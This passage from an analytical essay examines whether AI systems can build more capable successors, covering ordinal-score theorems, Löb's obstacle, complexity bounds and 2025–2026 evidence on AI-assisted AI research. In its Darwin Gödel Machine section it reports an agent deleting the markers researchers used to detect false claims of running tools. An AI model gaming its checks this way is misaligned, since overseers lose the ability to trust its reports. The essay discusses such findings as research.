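The measure covers one kind of mathematical knowledge. Alexander doesn't claim it is the only true measure of intelligence, and suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name. He also points out that Y may run faster than X and do better at tasks with a deadline, so descendants could seem better at solving problems while their mathematical knowledge declines. He compares this to a mathematical game in which a player cuts heads off a hydra, which grows new ones and seems to get bigger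 but always dies if the player keeps cutting.

Suppose a machine gives its successor everything it knows about chips, learning algorithms and programming, and makes it a thousand times faster, but leaves out one principle about enormous ordinals. The successor scores lower than its maker but is a much better engineer. It could then build an even better engineer that lacks one more such principle. The theorem allows this for any finite number of generations.

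Alexander argues that naming large ordinals takes pattern recognition, creativity and the ability to generalise, which are core parts of intelligence. That may well be true of agents that work up to large ordinals by themselves. But in the proof, X scores higher than Y by pasting Y's code into a simulator, which takes none of these abilities. A high score is therefore evidence of these abilities only if we know how the agent got it.

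Alexander also uses the pasting to answer the objection that simulating Y might take far more computing power than X has. Alexander replies that X never has to run the simulation. Programmers combine functions without executing them, and X can reason about P in the same way. This is correct, but it means X can know that P is a notation without knowing any program on Y's list. Similarly, someone who knows that a sealed encyclopedia is accurate would still have to open it to look up a fact.

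### Knowing the code without knowing the truthfulness

Alexander argues in a 2019 paper that a designer who wants a highly intelligent successor should make sure it does not believe mathematical falsehoods. But a designer could succeed at this without knowing it. The developers of a large language model have its complete code, but they can't tell from it whether all the model's beliefs are true. An AI system that trained its successor by similar methods would have the same problem, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

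Without this premise, a lone builder can create a successor that scores higher than itself. Let X be a truthful agent that knows its own code. X copies this code and adds the knowledge that the agent with X's code is truthful. The result, Y, is truthful, because everything X knows is true and so is the addition. Y knows X's code and that X is truthful, so by Alexander's theorem Y scores higher than X. Y can build a higher-scoring Z in the same way, and so on without end. X can do all this, but it can't know that Y is truthful. These gains have almost no practical value, since Y has learned only that X is truthful, which is another reason not to treat the score as a measure of design ability.

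Alexander discusses an AI that prints a duplicate of itself with the same score. He argues that the AI can't know that the duplicate is truthful, because it would then also know that it is truthful itself. William Reinhardt showed in 1985 that an idealised mechanical agent can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. The theorem gives the same result, since an agent that knew both would have to score higher than itself. Alexander's argument is sound, but it leaves the easiest way to build one's equal outside the theorem.

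It also matters when X learns that Y is truthful. Suppose X scores ω and trains a Y that scores ω². A mathematician whom X rightly trusts then tells X that Y is truthful. X can now recognise P as a notation, so its score rises above ω². *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* allows this kind of knowledge, and gives the example of an agent that accepts a large ordinal on the word of its mathematics professor. X did build a Y that scored higher than X did at the time, and overtook it only afterwards, by adding everything Y knows to its own knowledge.

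Y may also learn more after X builds it, leaving X's knowledge of the original code out of date. Alexander replies that at any moment Y has made only finitely many observations, and that we could tell X all of them before comparing the two. X would then score higher again. But this compares Y with a version of X that has information X did not have when it built Y.

A line of successors can improve through learning even though every maker outscores its successor when given the same information. Suppose that in the first year A scores 10 and builds B, which scores 9. By the second year, B has learned enough from the world to score 20, and it builds C, which scores 19. If we tell A everything B has observed, A scores at least 21. Each maker then still outscores its successor, as the theorem requires, but C scores far higher than A did in the first year.

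### Two builders who keep secrets

Alexander gets around the theorem through collaboration. X and X′ could each write part of Y's code and keep it secret from the other. If they trust each other, both may be able to trust Y. The proof fails for both because neither knows Y's full code, so Y may score higher than either.

Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin Law, which holds that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation. Even plants that normally fertilise themselves occasionally cross with others, for example when a storm damages the part that shields their pollen. He argues that an endless line of AGIs that each know the next to be truthful would likewise occasionally need a member with more than one maker.

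A single AI can't always escape the theorem by making two assistants and telling them to keep secrets. If X₀ created both X and X′ alone and can infer Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, then Y scores lower than X₀. Alexander speculates that people could use this for safety by building only one AGI, or by keeping different AGIs perfectly isolated from each other, so that the theorem would constrain how far each could reproduce.

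That seems a weak basis for a safety policy, because secrecy doesn't improve Y. If X and X′ later published their parts of the code, both would know all of it and immediately score higher than Y, although Y hadn't changed. The proof doesn't work when code is hidden, but that is no reason to expect a better machine. Collaboration may well produce better machines because two designers have more ideas than one, but that would be just as true if they shared everything.

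### Löb's theorem

A separate group of results concerns what a cautious designer would allow itself to build. These results rest on a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let S be a system of axioms and rules of proof that includes ordinary arithmetic. Logicians can code proofs as numbers, so S can express the statement "A is provable in S", written □A. Anyone who uses S presumably thinks that whatever it proves is true, and would like S to prove □A → A ("if A is provable, then A") for every statement A. Löb showed that S can prove □A → A only if it can also prove A.

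To see why, suppose that S proves □A → A. Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then A". S can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. A computer can check a proof mechanically, so S can also prove that L is provable.
2. L states that if L is provable, then A. Combining L with the provability of L gives a proof of A, so A is provable.
3. Since □A → A, it follows that A.
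4. So if L is provable, then A. But this is exactly what L states, so S has now proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and by step 4, A follows.

S has proved A from □A → A alone. Now let A be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □A → A becomes "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to the claim that S is consistent. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this only if it can also prove 0 = 1, in which case it is inconsistent. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

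### Why a cautious agent can't trust its equal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied this to machines that build machines. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the same pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent M takes an action only if it can prove in S that the action will achieve its goal. M considers building M′, which has the same goal, reasons in the same system and follows the same rule. M would like to argue:

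- M′ will act only if it has proved in S that the action achieves the goal.
- Whatever S proves is true.
- So whatever M′ does will achieve the goal.

Löb's theorem prevents M from proving the middle step. M can prove it for a system weaker than S, so it can approve a successor that reasons in that weaker system. That successor can approve only one that reasons in a still weaker system. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes this "Löbian obstacle" as a sequence of agents with successively weaker logical theories.

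M could easily write the code for M′, and perhaps for something much better, but its own rule forbids it to switch the result on. People who build AI release a system after testing it, without a proof that everything it does will serve its builders' goals. An AI that worked the same way would not face this obstacle. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* also questions whether insisting on proof makes an agent safer. Unlike proofs in pure mathematics, proofs about the real world have to start from assumed probabilities, including how reliable the agent's memory is, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

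Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, shows that the difficulty arises even if M only needs help with mathematics. Suppose M may act once it has verified a statement A, and it builds an assistant that looks for a proof of A in the same system S. If the assistant reports that it has found one, M knows that A is provable but can't conclude that A is true. M therefore has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. The same problem can arise without an assistant. M may have a short proof that a proof of A exists but be unable to act on A, because the proof of A itself is far too long to write out.

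These two cases are easily solved by letting M act on "A is provable" as well as on A. But this doesn't cover every case. M may prove "either A is true or A is provable", which should be good enough, without being able to prove either half. Or the condition for acting may be that every number has some property, and M may be able to prove that each particular case is provable without being able to prove the general statement.

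### Answers to the obstacle

Weaver adds a concept of *assertibility* to the system. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The system can infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible", which would make Löb's theorem apply again. Weaver proves that such a system can show that all its own theorems are assertible. He then lets M act on "A is assertible" whenever it could act on A itself. This resolves all the cases above.

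A successor that acts for itself is harder, because M has to approve every judgement it might later make. Weaver suggests that M could let its successor think but not act, or could restrict which parts of its own code it may rewrite. Otherwise, he says, the solutions become "nonstandard". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify the next and none reasons below a set strength. In a further sequence, from Weaver, the first agent must prove that the goal is assertible to degree κ₁, meaning assertible that it is assertible, and so on, κ₁ times. The next agent needs degree κ₂, which is one less than κ₁, and the degrees keep falling by one forever. A countdown from an actual number would end, so Weaver leaves the numbers undefined and adds axioms that each is one more than the next. Any finite part of this list of axioms is consistent,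 so the whole list is too. He doubts that the problem, as posed, has any standard solution.

Alexander's theorem rules out endless total endorsement, so these sequences may seem to contradict it. Alexander discusses some similar constructions, endless descending chains of mathematical theories, and argues that they work only in languages weaker than the one his agents understand.

The obstacle also affects theories of knowledge and belief. In the usual logics, agents assume that whatever they know or believe is true. If such an agent can also form sentences about its own knowledge, Löb's argument works with "known" in place of "provable", and the agent ends up knowing every statement, including false ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds this problem in several standard logics used to model agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy, and proposes two logics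 that avoid it.

Another option is to give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They define trust without mentioning proof, so that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. They sketch proofs that, under certain assumptions, agents that maximise expected utility have no reason to modify their later selves.

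The assumptions have to exclude agents that fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, forgets which one it pressed, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other turn, it will press red on this one too and get $5. It would get $10 if it reprogrammed itself to press green both times.

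In the most realistic of these results, the agent knows what rule its later self will use to decide, but not what it will do. This matters because a designer who could predict a successor's every move would have little need for the successor. But the result assumes that each self-modification changes the response to only one situation, and that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. They expect even an improved version of their theorems to be "woefully unrealistic".

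These results concern an agent that stays the same, but an intelligence explosion needs successors that improve. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version of the tiling problem, in which an AI has to build a successor more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy and helpful. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call reasoning about such a successor "Vingean reflection", after Vernor Vinge. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), they consider it one part of ensuring that an intelligence explosion serves human interests.

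Löb's theorem prevents a system from proving that everything it proves is true, but does not prevent it from proving that a particular change will never delete a backup or exceed a memory limit. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring a proof with every change a system makes to itself, so that people can prove properties of the system even though it rewrites itself. She thinks progress in software verification and language models makes this worth revisiting. Such proofs could make self-improvement safer even if they don't show that a change is an improvement.

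### The complexity argument

Another argument starts from description length. Legg and Hutter measured an environment's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and we can measure the complexity of a machine's code the same way.

Suppose a program of 10,000 bits receives no input, uses no random numbers, and prints the code of another program. Even if the printed code is a billion bits long, its shortest description is at most 10,000 bits, because running the first program reproduces it. If the first program prints many things, the description must also specify which one, but picking out one of a million outputs takes only about 20 more bits, plus a small fixed amount. So a closed, deterministic program can't print anything whose shortest description is much longer than the program.

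Even if no machine can build one more complex than itself, it doesn't follow that none can build one more intelligent, because complexity doesn't measure intelligence. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than a million bits, which makes it far more complex than our 10,000-bit program, but it can't do anything.

The bound does little to restrict performance, because a short program can run a long search. For example, a program could search for a strong chess player by holding a tournament between all possible programs of up to a million bits. Every program would play every other a thousand times, with a fixed number of computing steps per move, and the one with the most points would win. The instructions for this tournament could be quite short, perhaps 10,000 bits. The winner would do at least as well in the tournament as any other program of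 up to a million bits. It would still obey the bound, because the tournament's instructions are a complete description of it. No real computer could finish the tournament, but the bound does not depend on running time. If the contest were in designing AI instead of chess, the winner would be the best AI designer of up to a million bits by that test, and the bound would still hold.

Chess programmers have done a similar calculation on a feasible scale. A fairly short program can start from all checkmates and work backwards to find the best result in every position with a few pieces left. The resulting tables can fill terabytes and allow perfect play in endings that confuse grandmasters, but their shortest description is no longer than the program that generates them. Learned systems that outperform their makers are further examples.

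The bound does limit what a closed system can find out about the world. For example, a program with no input could print every ten-digit telephone number, but it could not determine which one is Mary's. Identifying hers takes about 33 more bits, which have to come from outside. A closed system therefore can't give its successor the results of experiments that nobody has done, unless it can calculate them from information it already has. But AI systems receive data, use random numbers and can run experiments, all of which can add to the complexity of what they build.

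### Von Neumann's threshold

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann considered a similar problem about machines that build machines. Living things reproduce, and simple organisms have evolved into complicated ones. This is puzzling because a machine that builds another seems to need a complete plan of it as well as the equipment to carry out the plan, which would make the maker more complicated than the machine it builds.

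Von Neumann's solution was a machine with a tape of instructions and three other parts. A constructor builds whatever the tape describes, a copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a controller runs the other two and puts the new tape into the new machine. If the tape describes these three parts, the machine builds a complete replica of itself. The tape does not have to describe itself, because the machine copies it. If the tape also describes another device, the machine builds a replica that includes that device and so has more parts than its parent.

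He concluded that machines below a threshold of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can reproduce and even build more complicated ones. This doesn't conflict with the bound on description length. The parent's tape already contained the description of the additional device, so the offspring's shortest description is no longer than the parent's. A random change to the tape can lengthen the offspring's shortest description, but the added information comes from outside the machine.

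Von Neumann's threshold resembles Hall's idea of a level above which a mind can improve itself without limit, but it concerns construction. A machine above von Neumann's threshold can build any machine that its tape describes, much as a sufficiently versatile factory could make any chip from a blueprint. Someone still has to design a better chip, and in Good's argument the machine must do that kind of design work.

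## What has been built that surpasses its builders

People regularly build machines that beat them at something. To judge whether such a case supports Good's argument, we need to know what the machine does better than its builders, who built it and with whose help, and whether it is also better than they are at building machines.

### Individuals and civilisation

Good expected his machine to design a mind greater than its own. Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that none of the billions of people who have lived has done this. If anything can, he argued, it is civilisation, meaning a great many people working for generations with books, mathematics, computers and the internet. "It is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI", he wrote. An AI made this way would contribute to civilisation's work as an individual does, but it could not develop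 an AI greater than itself, "no more than any of us can".

This turns the ambiguity in Good's "any man" into an objection, because the machine would have to out-design a whole civilisation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered nine days later, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that Chollet needs the general premise that no single system can get much further with a problem alone than civilisation has. Go is a counterexample. People had built up their knowledge of the game over many centuries, with teachers and libraries of recorded games. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, surpassed that knowledge after three days of playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Yudkowsky wrote that if building AI differs from Go in this respect, Chollet has to explain why.

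AlphaGo Zero refutes the general premise, but it surpassed civilisation only at playing Go. A company full of engineers built it, and it has never built a Go program itself. Chollet could still make the narrower claim that building minds takes a civilisation. His evidence is the human record, and Yudkowsky gives a good reason not to rely on it. Human brains are all much alike. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, so the limits of exceptional people are weak evidence about the limits of machines. By Chollet's reasoning, someone who studied only chimpanzees could conclude from the failure of the cleverest ones that no animal would ever build a rocket.

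Chollet also stressed how much people depend on their surroundings. Children who grow up without human company never acquire language properly, and he expected an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body to achieve no more than a clever person. Yudkowsky replied that civilisation had no outside teacher but "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play", and he saw no strong reason why machines couldn't do so faster. His reply answers the claim that a mind must get its knowledge from human culture, but it also implies that a lone mind may need something like a culture of its own.

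Chollet also argued that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out general intelligence. Yudkowsky answered with an example about predicting coin tosses. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 works only for coins with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails one chance in six, and with enough tosses its estimate approaches the bias of any coin. But if heads and tails strictly alternate, Laplace's rule keeps giving each a probability of about one half, while a person soon spots the pattern. In a world with patterns, each of these predictors is more general than the one before, and the theorem doesn't rule out people building a predictor more general than they are.

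The two also disagreed about whether brainpower limits progress in AI at all. Chollet claimed that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but kept ordinary computers, progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, because the computers would hold them back. Neither had data on this in 2017.

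Chollet's observation about individuals is weaker if the product only has to be better than its builder at one thing. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a program could learn, in eight to ten hours of play, to beat the person who wrote it. But Samuel relied on the people who built IBM's computers, and his program could not write programs.

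### Evolution and self-play

Natural selection has no intelligence, yet it produced intelligent brains. Humans are also better builders than selection in many respects. As Yudkowsky pointed out to Chollet, no animal evolved steel bones or wheels, because no series of small useful changes leads to them, while engineers routinely make cars and skyscrapers. Selection operated without outside help, but over billions of years and on an enormous number of organisms.

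Evolution therefore refutes any principle that a mind can come only from a greater mind. It is much weaker evidence about what designers can do, because evolution didn't understand what it was making. Its success doesn't show that a human-level mind can work out how to build a better one, or do so quickly.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue for Good's thesis, and his reply to Chollet applies the idea to the evolution of human brain size. Brains use a lot of energy, so selection enlarges them only while the extra tissue helps reproduction enough to offset the energy it uses. Our ancestors' brains kept growing over the last few million years, and Yudkowsky infers that the returns to extra brain were rising, presumably because the way brains worked was improving too. But these returns were in surviving offspring.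 If much of the gain came from outwitting rivals whose brains were also growing, returns could rise without a similar rise in the ability to design anything.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), is a better model of deliberate improvement because every step is known. Silver, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2018) describe it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*. Given a position, a neural network assigns a probability to each move and estimates who will win. A search program uses these numbers to look ahead, so it usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. AlphaZero plays games against itself using this search, and training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games. The improved network then enables the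 search to find even better moves.

AlphaZero began with the rules of chess and random moves. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it was stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs. Its makers could not have played at that level or taught it to do so.

AlphaZero's training produces a line of successors, in which each version of the network generates the games that a better version learns from. Stronger versions also generate better training games. To this limited extent, each version surpasses its predecessor at building successors as well as at playing. But people wrote the search and the learning procedure, and no version of AlphaZero could change them. Its gains also shrank as training went on. The rules of chess determine who has won, so AlphaZero could score millions of games without human judgement, whereas designers of a general intelligence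 have no equivalent rules for scoring it.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a feasible way to build one until capable language-model agents arrived. The system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

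It starts with one programming agent, made up of a language model and a simple scaffold that lets the model run commands and edit files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, and so are those with few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of tasks it failed, proposes an improvement to its own code and makes the change.
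3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. The agent joins the archive if it still works well enough to edit code, and otherwise the system discards it.

The archive exists because an unpromising agent can have excellent descendants. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real bug reports, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some changes improved the agent's tools for viewing and editing files. Others made the agent write several solutions and choose between them, or keep a record of earlier attempts.

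The final agent is much better at fixing bugs than the first, but both use the same language model, which Anthropic trained. The researchers wrote the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents could not alter that procedure. The final agent's SWE-bench score was about level with those of the best open-source agents designed by hand, so the system did not clearly surpass human designers.

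The agent became a better builder. When the original agent made every modification, performance improved less than when improved agents made the modifications. This is direct evidence, on a small scale, for the repeating step in Good's argument. The scale is small because changing the scaffold can only make better use of the existing model, and doesn't make the model itself more capable.

The researchers also found that agents optimise whatever the test rewards. When they asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tools, one agent deleted the markers the researchers used to detect such claims. A builder that judges its successors by a flawed test can therefore produce a line of successors whose scores rise without any real improvement.

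Later systems relaxed some of the limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its own tools while it works on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which picks parents differently, judging each agent by its "clade" (the agent and all its descendants). It does this because an agent that is good at tasks may be poor at producing better agents. Walsh draws the same distinction between doing a task and improving at it, and here engineers met it as a practical problem.

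The most direct successor is Hyperagents (2026), which also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits it with gains in several domains. Hyperagents still rewrites programs that call a language model. It doesn't train a more capable model, which takes far more computing power and a different kind of work.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves parts of that training process. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes a scoring function (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). Google's Gemini models then propose changes, and the system runs and scores each new version and draws on the better ones for further changes.

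Some of the results beat anything people had found. AlphaEvolve discovered a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best known method, from 1969. It also found a job-scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources. It made a matrix calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%.

That last result creates a feedback loop, since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and speeds up Gemini's training. Shorter training gives Google the same model sooner, but to get a better one, its engineers have to use the saved computing power for something useful. A 1% saving is also small. If every generation of Gemini shortened the training of the next by another 1%, it would take about 460 generations to make training a hundred times faster. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each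 cycle of the loop takes months.

AlphaEvolve is better than its makers at searching for programs that score well, provided someone can define a good program exactly in advance. People chose the problems it worked on and wrote the scoring functions.

### Research tasks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has published the most figures on how well AI systems do the work of building AI. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, describes a test that it repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

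The later Claude is plainly better at this part of building AI than the earlier one, and better than a person given one working day. Anthropic doesn't report what people would achieve in a month. It warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that nobody should read it as a speed-up of real training runs. A team that has tuned its code for years can't make it 52 times as fast.

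In a second experiment, with a less mechanical goal, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model well under the supervision of a weaker one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran experiments, shared their findings and reached 97%.

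The agents worked for 800 hours in total, roughly ten times what two people work in a week, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents found a method that scored well on the problem they were given, but this did not show that it works beyond that problem.

Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had sent an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and showed Claude models only what had happened up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. In an equal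 mix of the two kinds, Mythos Preview would have won about 42% of the time, so if the judge was fair, the researchers still had better judgement overall.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind this figure, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, called "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

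The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic got the figure by drawing about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorting them into a hierarchy of 542 types. Claude investigated how the company carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. Anthropic acknowledges using its own models this way. The figure also depends on where the rater draws the line between AL3 and AL4. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was one level below "leads". A slightly more generous rater could have reported 50% for the same work, and a stricter one 10%.

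The people in these arrangements are busy. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic found that its agents spend about 80% of session time waiting for human input, such as an instruction or an approval.

OpenAI made a similar claim the same month. In *Research acceleration*, it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set research priorities. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention, even among those its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI aims to have a fully fledged AI researcher by March 2028.

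### Questions without a scoring rule

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that the AI companies had not set up for them. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the people who had written the original papers reviewed the two results and rejected both.

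Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR judged in June to be not far ahead of its rivals, and got a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge work that competes with their own too harshly. Still, the result fits the company figures. Agents reached 97% on a problem with a numerical score, but failed when they had to decide what counted as a convincing answer.

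This gap matters for the argument because designing a more intelligent successor requires deciding what to improve and how to tell whether it has improved. Anthropic accepts that people are still better than Claude at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. But it argues that major new ideas in AI come years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work Claude does well. This plausibly explains how a company gets from one model to the next, but it gives less reason to expect that Claude could keep the process going after the people who choose the direction had left.

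### How much faster AI improves with AI's help

A broader test than any single task is whether a company that uses AI improves its models faster. Anthropic's engineers certainly produce more code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much per day as in 2024. Citing the company's filing for its stock market listing, Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that by the third quarter the average volume per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 figure.

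In July, METR (2026) calculated that the eightfold increase in code could reflect very different gains in coding speed, depending on whether code can replace other work. If code is of little use without other work, such as planning experiments, researchers will spend the time they save on that other work. To produce 8 times as much code in about a third of the time, they must be coding at least 23 times as fast, and METR calculates that they would be 2.75 times as productive overall. If extra code can replace most other work, researchers will spend nearly twice as long on coding, so they need to produce only 4.2 times as much per hour.

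Asking people how much AI helps them is no more reliable. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report on similar grounds. It found that a survey with a small sample and coarse questions did not support the report's conclusion, and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

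The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining data on Anthropic's models, including several unreleased ones, and interviewed about 15 employees. They compared how quickly scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025.

Anthropic's own estimates had been cautious. Its public report in August put the speed-up of its research from AI at less than twofold. A confidential version gave a central estimate only slightly under 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In September, in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic again found no sustained twofold acceleration. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's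 estimate as at least 1.5. These figures and METR's are close together:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

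METR's estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The result also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's methods.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. But the index measures performance on tasks with checkable answers, where AI improves fastest. "Twice as fast" also refers to points on this index, and each point may not represent the same amount of improvement. METR notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal.

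Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other AI developers. More generally, public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

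If the estimate is roughly right, it bears on the dispute between Chollet and Yudkowsky, because it means that more thinking speeds up AI development and that human brains were a bottleneck. Anthropic's engineers now merge over 45 times as much code as in 2024 and run tens of thousands of agents, yet its models improve only about twice as fast. Most of the extra work must have little value or be held up by a shortage of something else, such as computing power or human attention.

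### Successors built without people

As of the end of November 2026, nobody had publicly reported an AI system that produced a more capable general successor without people. Anthropic said in June that "we are not there yet", and in its September index it found no area of research that Claude handles entirely by itself. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in autumn interviews that human researchers remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

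Several times a year, people use an AI model to help build a better one. Anthropic told investors that it uses each version of Claude to help build the next, and the next version is usually better, including at building AI. The builder is a company of people and machines working together. The new Claude usually surpasses the previous one, and it surpasses most individual engineers at many tasks, but nobody has shown that it surpasses the company.

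Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it has little confidence in this. But we can't use the trend in how fast people and AI improve models together to predict when the people will become unnecessary. A company could progress at ten times its old pace and still need a few hundred people to notice when the agents are improving the wrong thing.

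As a rough estimate from METR's figures, if progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic's staff would still progress at about 60% of the present pace without AI. The opposite experiment would be to give Claude the company's chips, data and budget for a normal release cycle, with no human involvement, and see whether it produced a better model. No company has reported trying this.
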